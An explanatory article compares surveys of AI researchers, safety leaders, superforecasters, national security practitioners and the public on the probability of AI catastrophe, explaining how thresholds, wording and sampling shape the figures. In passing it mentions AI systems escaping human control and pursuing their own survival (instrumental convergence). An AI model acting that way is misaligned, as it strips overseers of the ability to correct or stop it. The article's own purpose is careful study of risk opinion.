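# How professional background and group affiliation shape views on catastrophic risk from AI

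## What is being compared, and who counts as an expert?

Artificial intelligence (AI) already does harm on a small scale, from crashes of self-driving cars to biased hiring software. Many researchers think more capable systems could do harm on a far larger scale, but they disagree widely about how likely that is. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter (Grey and Segerie, 2025), sorts the possible routes to such harm by cause. People might misuse AI, for instance to design a biological weapon. An AI system might pursue goals its makers never intended. The problem of making a system pursue the goals its developers or users intend is called alignment. Harm might also build up without any single person or system being responsible, as societies come to depend on AI and power concentrates among those who control it.

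In May 2023, many prominent AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Other scientists of similar standing think the risk is negligible. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites estimates ranging from near zero (Yann LeCun) to 99 percent (Roman Yampolskiy), both from computer scientists. Opinions also differ between occupations, research communities and political camps. Comparing these opinions takes care because people who seem to disagree have often answered different questions.

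### Catastrophe, extinction and P(doom)

Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large harm, and every research team sets its own threshold for "very large". Grey and Segerie set theirs at about a tenth of the world's population, and they call harm catastrophic only if humanity could recover from it. The Black Death, which killed a third of Europe's population, was a catastrophe in this sense, since the survivors rebuilt. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future.

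P(doom) is an informal name for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The term began among rationalists, an online community devoted to clear reasoning, and spread in 2023. People tend to quote the number without explanation. Grey and Segerie, who list the figures of twelve well-known people, point out that many experts give no timeframe and that "doom" can mean extinction or permanent disempowerment. They list Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, at 46 percent, which covers every way in which humanity might irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI. His estimate for extinction alone is about 20 percent. Comparing his 46 percent with another person's 20 percent for extinction would therefore suggest a disagreement that may not exist.

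Estimates from a single panel vary widely with the threshold of harm and the deadline. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports May and June 2026 results from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public who answer repeated surveys. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The panel also estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. For 2050, the median expert put that chance at 1 percent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 5 percent if it is rapid. With rapid progress, the median estimate was 10 percent for 2100 and 1 percent for 2030.

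The same label can mean different things in different studies. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists about 24 kinds of AI risk over five years. They defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage on a similar scale to things like democracy and privacy. A $100 billion loss is therefore a catastrophe in their study, but LEAP puts it in the lower tier, along with an accident that kills 50 people. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their own thresholds may not be equally severe. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

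Existential catastrophe is even harder to define. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The researchers wanted to stay close to the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, which includes the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. But one of them explained in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies* that they could find no satisfying test for whether that, or an "unrecoverable dystopia", had happened. They settled on extinction, or a collapse that keeps the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for a million years. On that definition, the worried experts put the risk by 2100 at 20 percent and the sceptics, mostly forecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. The definition excludes a future in which machines run a booming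 economy and keep a few million humans alive, though many people would call that doom.

### Training, work, affiliation and advocacy

Descriptions of who thinks what often conflate four facts about a person: their training (what they studied), their current work, their affiliations (ties to an employer, research community, movement or party), and their advocacy (public work for a particular outcome). A committed advocate is someone who does such public work, whether or not they are also an expert.

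A person can belong to several groups at once, which is called having overlapping identities. For example, a woman with a doctorate in physics might test AI models for dangerous behaviour at a frontier company (one that develops the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind) and campaign at weekends for a treaty to slow AI down. She is a physicist, a safety researcher, a company employee and a campaigner, but a pollster who lets her tick one box will record just one of these.

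Field asked 111 survey respondents what best described their current work and sorted them into academics, industry staff and safety researchers. But most of the safety researchers had come through a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, which also funded the survey. In this sample, it is therefore impossible to separate the effect of doing safety work from that of belonging to the community around the programme.

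Three communities come up constantly in the dispute:

- AI safety is the research community concerned with preventing severe harm from AI, including loss of human control. Its members work on alignment, on tests for dangerous abilities and on rules for the companies that build the models.
- AI ethics is the research community concerned mainly with present harms, such as discrimination, surveillance and concentrated corporate power. A complaint that fits its priorities, and that *Why They Disagree* (2025) records from several speakers on AI risk, is that attention to existential danger crowds out more concrete harms.
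- Effective altruism is a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. It has funded much of the early work on existential risk from AI, so its membership overlaps with that of AI safety.

### Four kinds of expert

No licence or degree certifies anyone as an expert on AI catastrophe, so each research team sets its own criteria for who counts as an expert. The term "AI expert" has come to cover people who know quite different things.

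Conference authors are the largest group. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed researchers who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 responded in October 2023. These researchers know how the technology works and how quickly it has improved. But Grace and colleagues call them "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting" and warn that they may know little about the non-technical factors that shape AI's effects on the world. Someone who has spent a career on image recognition may also never have studied how a system could escape human control.

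Safety specialists study catastrophic risk from AI. Field found that 63 percent of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as their own survival. Safety researchers were more familiar with such ideas than their colleagues were, but slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts.

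Policy and risk professionals qualify as experts under broader criteria. Saeri and colleagues admitted anyone with two years in a relevant role, such as one at a think tank or government agency, or with three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk. These professionals' knowledge of institutions is directly relevant to estimates of catastrophic risk. In LEAP, forecasters disagreed about whether AI could kill a tenth of humanity partly because some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first, which a machine-learning degree is not much help in predicting.

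Superforecasters are generalists with an outstanding record of forecasting questions that were later settled. A 2022 tournament on existential risk compared them with specialists in the relevant fields. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the two groups as having "distinctive claims to knowledge about humanity's future". The superforecasters' claim rests on habits that work across subjects, such as starting from how often similar things have happened. But they earned their record on short-term questions, and there is little evidence that their skill carries over to technical questions about the year 2100.

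### Reading a survey figure

Suppose five people estimate the chance of a catastrophe at 0, 1, 5, 10 and 90 percent. The median, or middle answer, is 5 percent, and the mean, the sum divided by five, is 21.2 percent. Both are valid, but the median describes a typical respondent and doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are, while one very worried person can raise the mean considerably. If that person never returns the questionnaire, the median falls to 3 percent and the mean to 4 percent.

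Real answers are lopsided in the same way. When Grace and colleagues asked for the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, the median was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent. A separate random group answered the same question with a 100-year limit, and their median was 5 percent and their mean 14.4 percent, so adding a time limit does not always change the answers much. Writers can make the same answers look more or less alarming by choosing whether to quote the mean or the median. Studies also differ in which they report. LEAP's headline figures are medians, while the probabilities in Saeri and colleagues' study are means.

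The response rate is the share of invited people who answer. Grace and colleagues reached 18,459 working addresses and got replies from 15 percent. A low rate distorts the result only if those who reply think differently from those who don't, for example because worried people are keener to answer. Grace and colleagues kept their invitation vague for this reason, and they found no signs of such a bias large enough to matter much. Saeri and colleagues, who let some participants nominate themselves, warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more concerned than experts in general.

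The audience at a public event at Harvard University is an extreme case. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked them nearly the same question before the event began, and the median answer fell in the 40 to 60 percent band. People who choose to attend an event about extinction are not a representative sample of any wider group. The wording had also changed slightly, and AI had advanced for more than two years since the survey of researchers.

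Nobody can check these numbers against past outcomes, because AI has never caused human extinction. With weather forecasts, anyone can count how often it rained on days given a 30 percent chance of rain. Two of the speakers in *Why They Disagree* conclude that putting a probability on AI doom is invalid, because a valid estimate needs earlier occurrences and a known mechanism. The usual answer is that a probability can also express how strongly someone believes something, given what they know. Saeri and colleagues describe their own figures as summaries of belief. They found more disagreement about risks without precedent, such as misalignment, than about risks with a track record, such as cybercrime.

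Researchers can still check whether a person's beliefs are coherent. Anything that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050, yet 196 of the participants in the survey by Grace and colleagues gave an event a lower probability at a later date. Researchers can also score people on nearer-term questions, although questions designed for scoring have their own problems. LEAP asked its members what share of the panel would, in 2030, describe AI progress as "rapid". The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the average answer, 23 percent, as the chance that experts gave to rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the pseudonymous critic titotal, showed why a forecast of the panel's verdict differs from a forecast of AI progress itself. Someone might think that rapid progress has a 23 percent chance of happening, that the panel would have a 90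 percent chance of recognising it, and that the panel would have a 20 percent chance of wrongly describing slower progress as "rapid". That person should put the chance of a "rapid" verdict at 36 percent. The institute corrected its wording and maintained that its main findings stood, but no one can now say which question the respondents thought they were answering.

### Why groups might differ

If a careful survey with a fixed threshold and date still finds safety researchers more worried than other computer scientists, there are four possible explanations, and several may be true at once.

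People who are already alarmed by AI may seek jobs in AI safety, while people who find the idea of catastrophic risk silly do not. This would be a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the people who join a group or answer a survey already differ from those who do not. To detect it, researchers would have to record people's opinions before they enter the field and check whether those who later join already held different views from those who don't.

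Training may change views, since years of reading, supervision and time spent with like-minded colleagues can alter what seems plausible. Useful evidence would come from following trainees over time and comparing them with similar people who applied but did not get in. An oversubscribed course that allocated places by lottery would be close to ideal for this comparison.

The groups may disagree because they have different information, in which case giving them the same material should narrow the gap. Field ran a similar test. He randomly gave each respondent one of four short readings, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article for comparison, and measured agreement with nine statements before and after. Opinion moved slightly towards concern, but too little to establish that the readings had any effect. Only 87 of the 111 respondents got past this stage,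 and a passage that takes under five minutes to read is a poor substitute for a whole literature, so the result is only weak evidence against the information explanation.

Self-interest or group loyalty may bias judgement. An engineer with shares in an AI company has a reason to believe its products are safe, and a campaigner whose reputation depends on warnings has a reason to believe they are dangerous. Loyalty can bias people even when no money is involved, through what psychologists call cultural cognition, the tendency to judge risks in ways that fit the values of one's own social group. Researchers could test for these biases by comparing people with equal knowledge but different stakes, tracking the views of people who change employers, or comparing anonymous answers with public ones. They could also present the same argument twice, attributing it first to a friendly source and then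 to a hostile one.

A survey taken at one moment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because each would produce the same gap. The explanation matters for deciding whom to believe. If the gap comes from better information, the better-informed group deserves more weight. If selection produces all of it, the gap mostly reflects who was recruited into each group and is little evidence about AI. Training is harder to judge, because the same course can teach people something true and press them to conform.

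## How far apart are the estimates of different professions?

In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, polled 67 British and American computer scientists and asked them, among other things, about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered that question called the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, recount Michie's poll and report a larger one of their own, in which they asked four groups with different outlooks the same question.

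### Four groups in 2012 and 2013

Müller and Bostrom invited about 550 people between November 2012 and May 2013 and counted 170 responses. They chose the following groups:

- Theorists who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI in Thessaloniki. Most did no technical work, and many were critical of claims that progress in AI would be easy.
- The AGI community, who had attended two linked conferences in Oxford on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. They wanted the field to return to that goal, and the vast majority did technical work.
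- Greek AI researchers, who belonged to a national association that admits only published researchers.
- The 100 most-cited living authors in AI, who were mostly senior and often American.

Respondents had to assume that machines will at some point be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They then divided 100 percent between five possible long-term effects on humanity, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". On average, the AGI community gave existential catastrophe 24 percent, the theorists 18 percent, the most-cited authors 8 percent and the Greek researchers 6 percent.

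Müller and Bostrom describe this as a difference between "theoretical" and "technical" groups and count the AGI community as theoretical. That label fits poorly, since they report that nearly all of that community did technical work. Philosophers were also a small minority of the whole sample, with 20 responses compared with 107 from computer scientists. The AGI community and the most-cited authors were both largely technical, yet the AGI community thought catastrophe three times as likely. A shared belief about what AI research should aim for most clearly set the AGI community apart, so this looks more like a gap between communities than between professions.

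The AGI community was also more hopeful than the most-cited authors, giving an "extremely good" outcome a 28 percent chance, compared with 20 percent. Its median member saw a 90 percent chance that machines would greatly surpass humans within 30 years of matching them, while the medians of the other groups were between 50 and 60 percent. People who expect AI to become that powerful have reason to expect both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. But beliefs about how far AI will go can't explain the whole pattern, because the theorists were worried too, and their median estimate that machines would surpass humans this way was 60 percent, close to the Greek researchers' 55 percent.

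The samples were small and uneven. The response rate was 65 percent in the AGI community, 49 percent among the theorists, 29 percent among the most-cited authors and 10 percent in the Greek association. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences that the theorists and the AGI community attended, so those people knew who was asking. The Greek average rests on 26 people, so one respondent switching from 0 to 100 percent would have raised it by nearly four points. Some sceptics refused to take part. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had given a keynote talk in Thessaloniki, called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers, too few to tell whether non-respondents held different views.

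### Safety researchers in 2020 and 2021

In May 2021 a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment, sent two questions to about 117 people who studied long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. The recipients worked at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the funder Open Philanthropy and two university centres, in Oxford and Berkeley, or had recently left OpenAI. One question asked how likely it was that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30 percent and the mean about 40 percent. The other question asked how likely the same outcome was because of too little technical safety research. The median answer was 20 percent and the mean about 30 percent.

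On the question about intentions, the median answer was 70 percent among MIRI staff and 26 percent among OpenAI staff. These medians come from a handful of people, since only five respondents said they worked at MIRI and 17 named no employer. Individual answers differed even more, with one respondent giving 2 percent and another 96 percent.

The organiser, who worked in the field himself, had predicted in 2017 that at least 80 percent of safety researchers at five of these organisations would see more than a 10 percent chance of a drastic loss through unsolved safety problems. In the survey, 11 of the 19 respondents from that group (58 percent) did, so he had overestimated how widely his colleagues shared this concern.

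A second team had surveyed an overlapping population less than a year earlier, asking 75 researchers for the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI at any time. Their median was 10 percent and their mean 23 percent. These figures ought to have been higher than the MIRI researcher's, because the second team also counted catastrophes in which people misuse AI. Several things may have pushed them down:

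- MIRI staff were a much smaller share of the sample, with one among the 43 people who named an affiliation.
- The second team approached more organisations, including some that did not focus mainly on advanced AI.
- Respondents chose from a list with fourteen options below 10 percent and only two above 90 percent, which may have made low answers seem normal.
- People answering the MIRI researcher may have known that he considered the risk high.

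The two medians for what is nominally one small profession differ by a factor of three, as do the averages for the AGI community and the most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey. When two professions are polled in separate surveys, a gap of that size between them could easily come from differences in how the questions were worded and who was sent the survey.

### Experts, superforecasters and the public in 2026

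A better comparison comes from asking several groups the same question at the same time, as LEAP does. The experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were 97 think-tank researchers, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. They answered alongside 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. In the ninth wave, held between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the experts gave a median estimate of 62 percent for an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. On the same question, the Forecasting Research Institute reports a median of 70 percent among superforecasters and 35 percent among the public.

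The public was by far the least worried group. Experts and superforecasters most often expected the harm to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Both groups thought that such an event, if it ever happens, has a 50% chance of happening by 2035.

Whether superforecasters are more or less worried than AI experts depends on the question's threshold for harm. Superforecasters have a reputation for being relaxed about AI, and forecasters made up most of the sceptics who gave 0.12 percent in the adversarial collaboration. Their higher answer here is consistent with that, because someone can expect a deadly software failure in a power grid and still think that humanity will survive AI.

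The panel's question about an AI-related catastrophe is far more demanding, because the catastrophe must kill more than a tenth of humanity, or more than 800 million people at today's population. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) puts the panel experts' overall estimate at 0.3 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050. The 2022 forecasting tournament used the same threshold for catastrophe, according to the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

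The panel also estimated the risk under slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and the median expert put the risk at 0.08 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2100. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, and the median expert gave a 10 percent chance of an AI-related catastrophe on this scale by 2100 and a 15 percent chance of one from any cause, including pandemics and nuclear war. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI in the rapid scenario and about 30 percent in the slow one.

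### Economists and computer scientists

LEAP also compares economists directly with AI researchers, at least on how fast they expect AI to develop. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. Individual experts still disagreed a great deal. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), this disagreement made up about half of all the variation in the forecasts.

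This finding covers only AI progress and adoption, because the Forecasting Research Institute left questions about risk to later waves. An economist and a computer scientist who expect the same progress could still disagree about whether companies will lose control of their systems, or how quickly governments would respond to an early disaster. The institute's summary of the ninth wave gives a single median for all the experts, so it doesn't show whether economists are less worried about catastrophe. The earlier result does weaken the common explanation that economists worry less because they expect AI to advance more slowly.

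### AI safety leaders

The highest recent estimates for an existential outcome come from leaders in AI safety. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security for leaders in the field of existential risk. In February 2026, before the summit, its organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 people who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent. The middle half of the answers ran from 14 to 50 percent, and the full range was 5 to 95 percent.

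These figures are hard to compare with others, partly because the question never mentioned AI as the cause. Most respondents probably had AI in mind, but one wrote that much of their probability came from events such as a nuclear war following the collapse of civilisation. The phrase "permanent human disempowerment" was also open to interpretation. One respondent put extinction alone below 10 percent and thought disempowerment considerably more likely, but added that disempowerment might not be bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

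One critic estimated that the people invited to the event represented only about 30 percent of thinking on existential risk and AI safety, and objected to presenting their answers as the view of the field's leaders. The organisers agreed that the event drew on people already focused on existential risk, but said that they held a wide range of views.

### National security and foreign policy specialists

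Until 2026, surveys rarely covered the officials who would have to respond to an AI disaster. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 American national security practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87 percent had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. More than 93 percent of participants had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so they are not typical of soldiers or diplomats. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the project, published a statement in 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely.

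The practitioners' median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 percent, and the middle half of answers ranged from 15 to 75 percent. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10 million people before 2050, 26 percent of them chose a probability of 10 percent or more, but most gave a lower figure, typically between 1 and 5 percent. A majority put the chance that AI causes human extinction within 50 years below 1 percent.

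These answers are compatible. AI could escape human control in one company or one weapons system without killing millions, and some respondents worried that people would gradually lose oversight without noticing how much they had handed over. A person can also give a fairly low probability and still be alarmed by it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept in exchange for the benefits of leading in AI. Of the 56 people who gave a figure for both the risk and the limit, 45 percent put the risk in a higher range than they considered acceptable, and another 16 percent put it in the same range.

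The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank and membership organisation, surveyed a broader group at almost the same time. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal report 362 responses, collected between 30 April and 16 June 2026, from the council's members and a network of foreign policy institutes. More than 80 percent expected international rules on AI to be more fragmented than coherent in 2035. Only 5 percent thought domestic institutions would keep pace with the technology.

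The answers to the Council on Foreign Relations' questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe. It covered subjects such as who will be able to build the most advanced AI, who will set standards and whether military AI makes war between great powers more likely. It also asked how a serious AI accident within three years would change respondents' expectations, and more than 70 percent replied that it would make governance more coherent. The council's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* concludes from this that an accident is the most likely trigger for change. But respondents never estimated how likely an accident was, and a similar share expected a binding treaty to have the same effect.

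If the foreign policy experts in the survey differ from a younger group of AI researchers, the cause might be age rather than profession. Of the respondents who gave their age, 41 percent were 65 or older. Only 32 percent of this group expected a few actors to dominate advanced AI in 2035, compared with 61 percent of those aged 35 to 49. The professional labels also overlap. Of the respondents who described their work, 17 percent gave AI or computer science research as their main field, and 10 percent gave economics or development.

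### Which gaps survive the same question?

The table brings together the figures that come closest to being comparable. All estimates are percentages.

| Group | Date | Threshold | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorists of AI | Nov 2012 | Existential catastrophe, assuming human-level AI | None | Mean 18 |
| AGI community | Dec 2012 | Same | None | Mean 24 |
| Greek AI researchers | Apr 2013 | Same | None | Mean 6 |
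| Most-cited AI authors | May 2013 | Same | None | Mean 8 |
| Safety and strategy researchers, second team's survey | 2020 | Existential catastrophe due to AI, including misuse | None | Median 10, mean 23 |
| Safety and strategy researchers, MIRI researcher's survey | May 2021 | Drastic loss of the future's value because AI does not do what its deployers intend | None | Median 30, mean 40 |
| AI conference authors surveyed by Grace and colleagues | Oct 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 100 years | Median 5, mean 14.4 |
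| AI safety leaders | Feb 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | Median 25, mean 34 |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | AI-related catastrophe, over 10% of humanity dead within five years | 2050 | Median 2 |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | Same | 2100 | Median 2 if progress is slow, 10 if rapid |
| National security practitioners | Apr–July 2026 | AI catastrophe, over 10 million dead | 2050 | 26% of them gave at least 10 |
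| National security practitioners | Apr–July 2026 | AI operates outside human control | Ten years | Median 33 |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | AI-driven event, 50 dead or $100 billion of damage | 2050 | Median 62 |
| LEAP superforecasters | May–June 2026 | Same | 2050 | Median 70 |
| LEAP public | May–June 2026 | Same | 2050 | Median 35 |

Several gaps remain when everyone answers the same question. The AGI community's probability of existential catastrophe was three to four times that of the two mainstream groups of AI researchers. MIRI's median estimate was nearly three times OpenAI's. In LEAP, experts thought a moderately large harm event almost twice as likely as the public did. The LEAP result is by far the best supported, because the other two rest on small groups that may have had low response rates or attracted unusual respondents.

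The gap between AI safety leaders and ordinary AI researchers is probably real too. The two groups answered similar questions, both covering disempowerment as well as extinction over roughly the same period, and their median estimates were 25 and 5 percent. The true difference may be less than fivefold, because the safety leaders could include causes other than AI and answered more than two years later, after advances that might also have raised the researchers' estimates. Neither factor seems large enough to explain the gap, particularly since extinction from other causes would have to be very likely to account for much of a 25 percent estimate.

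Other contrasts come largely from differences in the questions. The safety leaders' estimate of 25 percent is more than twelve times the LEAP experts' 2 percent, but it covers the period to 2100 rather than 2050. It also includes futures in which machines take permanent control and leave everyone alive, while the LEAP estimate covers only mass death. The LEAP experts' estimate for 2100 under rapid progress was 10 percent, which reduces the ratio to two and a half. This comparison somewhat understates the gap because it assumes rapid progress for the LEAP experts, while only 22 percent of the safety leaders saw at least an even chance of AGI by 2030. With matching assumptions about progress, the LEAP figure for 2100 would fall somewhere between 2 and 10 percent, and part of the remaining gap would still come from the safety leaders' inclusion of disempowerment.

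National security practitioners gave a higher median estimate than safety leaders for AI operating outside human control (33 percent versus 25 percent), but most of them put extinction within 50 years below 1 percent. The higher median therefore does not by itself show that they are more worried.

Estimates can differ much more between questions than between groups. LEAP experts' median for 2050 was 62 percent for the lower threshold of harm and 2 percent for the higher one, a factor of about 30. The groups above differ by factors of two to five on the same or nearly the same question. The adversarial collaboration is the exception, with the worried experts' estimate more than 160 times the sceptics' on a single definition. Its organisers recruited people because they disagreed, so the gap between the two camps does not show how far apart typical members of two professions are.

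## Why do surveys of AI researchers give such different pictures?

When Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in October 2023, between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The following summer, a team at University College London asked AI researchers what one thing about AI worried them most, and only 3.4 percent of the answers mentioned existential risk. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) presents this result as a corrective to the AI safety community's focus on "long-term, speculative risks".

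### A probability and a top worry

Both results can be true because one team asked researchers for a probability and the other asked what worried them most. A researcher can give extinction a 10 percent chance and still worry most about fake news, which is already spreading.

Respondents to the 2023 survey also put more familiar harms first when asked about concern. Grace and colleagues gave 1,345 of them a list of eleven scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came first, with 86 percent saying it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion with 79 percent. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals came seventh.

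Researchers can also be optimistic overall and still take extinction seriously. In the London survey, 87 percent thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9 percent thought the risks were greater. In the 2023 survey, 68 percent thought good long-run outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent or more. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao, Calice and Brossard, in which the largest group, 41 percent, saw both high risks and high benefits.

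One in ten of the 2023 respondents gave at least a 25 percent chance to an outcome on the scale of human extinction. If people ranked their worries by multiplying the probability of a harm by its size, far more than 3 percent should have named extinction. Perhaps most researchers don't rank worries that way, and a distant danger troubles them less than a present one. Or they may have little confidence in their probabilities, having given a number only because a questionnaire required one.

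### Who received the questionnaires

For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found email addresses for 20,066 of the roughly 21,800 authors they had identified. They first tested a $50 payment by offering it to each person in one of two small groups. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so they offered the payment to everyone. Most participants saw only a random selection of the questions, which kept the survey short.

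The London team, O'Donovan and colleagues, gathered 43,325 papers from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. The papers were posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four categories: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision and computational linguistics. They had 165,226 authors, and the team emailed a random sample of 99,516, sending two reminders and offering no payment. Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, 7,595 people started the survey and 5,318 finished it. The team analysed the 4,260 finished surveys from people who had ticked a consent box.

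The London sample therefore covers a wider population. It includes scientists from other fields who use AI as a tool and social scientists who study its effects, while the 2023 sample consists of people who had recently published at the main technical venues. This may explain some of the difference in results, but neither team asked the other's question, so nobody can say how much.

The published response rates are also calculated in different ways. The London team reports 7.6 percent, which counts everyone who started. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 survey, puts the London rate at 4 percent in an *FAQ* replying to critics, counting only the responses analysed. The 2023 survey's 15 percent excludes addresses that did not work. Dividing finished questionnaires by all the addresses used gives rates of about 13 percent for the 2023 survey and 5 percent for the London one.

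Both teams collected responses before most of the recent progress in AI. Their results show what researchers thought in 2023 and 2024, and opinions may have changed a lot since.

### Four versions of the extinction question

The range of 38 to 51 percent in the 2023 survey comes from four questions. Nearly everyone answered the first, in which they had to assume that machines would eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100 percent among five long-run outcomes, much as Müller and Bostrom's respondents had. Human extinction was the example given of an extremely bad outcome. The other three questions dealt more directly with extinction or similar disempowerment, and each participant received one of them.

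| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median (%) | Mean (%) | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming machines surpass humans at every task | 2,704 | 5 | 9 | 38% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5 | 16.2 | 47% |
| Human inability to control future AI causes the same | 661 | 10 | 19.4 | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause the same within 100 years | 655 | 5 | 14.4 | 41% |

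The answers to the question about control are too high to fit with the others. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the median answer for loss of control was twice as high. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the groups were random and should have had similar beliefs. Psychologists call this kind of error the conjunction fallacy. People often judge a specific story more likely than the broader event that includes it, perhaps because a named cause makes the event easier to imagine.

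However, the doubling of the median exaggerates the effect. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5 and 10 percent. When 47 percent of a group answer 10 or more, the median is likely to be 5, and when 51 percent do, it is 10. A four-point shift in the share of people answering 10 or more was therefore enough to double the median. The means differ less. The effect is still probably real, since Grace and colleagues found the same medians of 5 and 10 percent with much smaller groups in 2022.

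It is also odd that the first question in the table produced the lowest mean, because its premise that very powerful AI will exist should raise the estimated risk. The format probably explains this. Someone dividing 100 percent among five outcomes has to leave room for the other four, while someone asked only about extinction has no other outcomes to weigh it against.

Wording had much larger effects on forecasts of when AI would surpass humans. When Grace and colleagues asked about machines outperforming humans at every task, the combined forecast gave this a 50 percent chance by 2047. When they asked about every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing, the date was 2116. They treat such results as evidence that even the combined answers to any one question are not an accurate guide.

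An even larger effect appeared in a 2023 study of college graduates by the Forecasting Research Institute. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when people answered in percentages. It was 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning. Grace and colleagues think their respondents might show a similar effect to some degree, though training in mathematics may protect them. Their four versions all used percentages, so agreement between them can't show whether their 5 percent would hold in the "1 in X" format.

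### How the London team sorted the worries

O'Donovan and colleagues let people describe their greatest worry in their own words and received 3,718 non-blank answers. One researcher sorted a tenth of them into 65 categories. After discussion, the team reduced these to 51 and sorted the remaining answers by hand, assigning each to up to three categories. The most common were malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and effects on jobs (7.1 percent). The worries varied somewhat with respondents' employers, gender and belief in AGI.

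Existential risk, at 3.4 percent, amounts to about 126 people. But several neighbouring categories contain worries that other researchers might have counted with it:

- alignment and control (4.0 percent)
- the development of superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0 percent)
- unspecified fears about safety (1.6 percent)
- disempowerment, meaning a loss of human agency or meaning through automation (1.0 percent).

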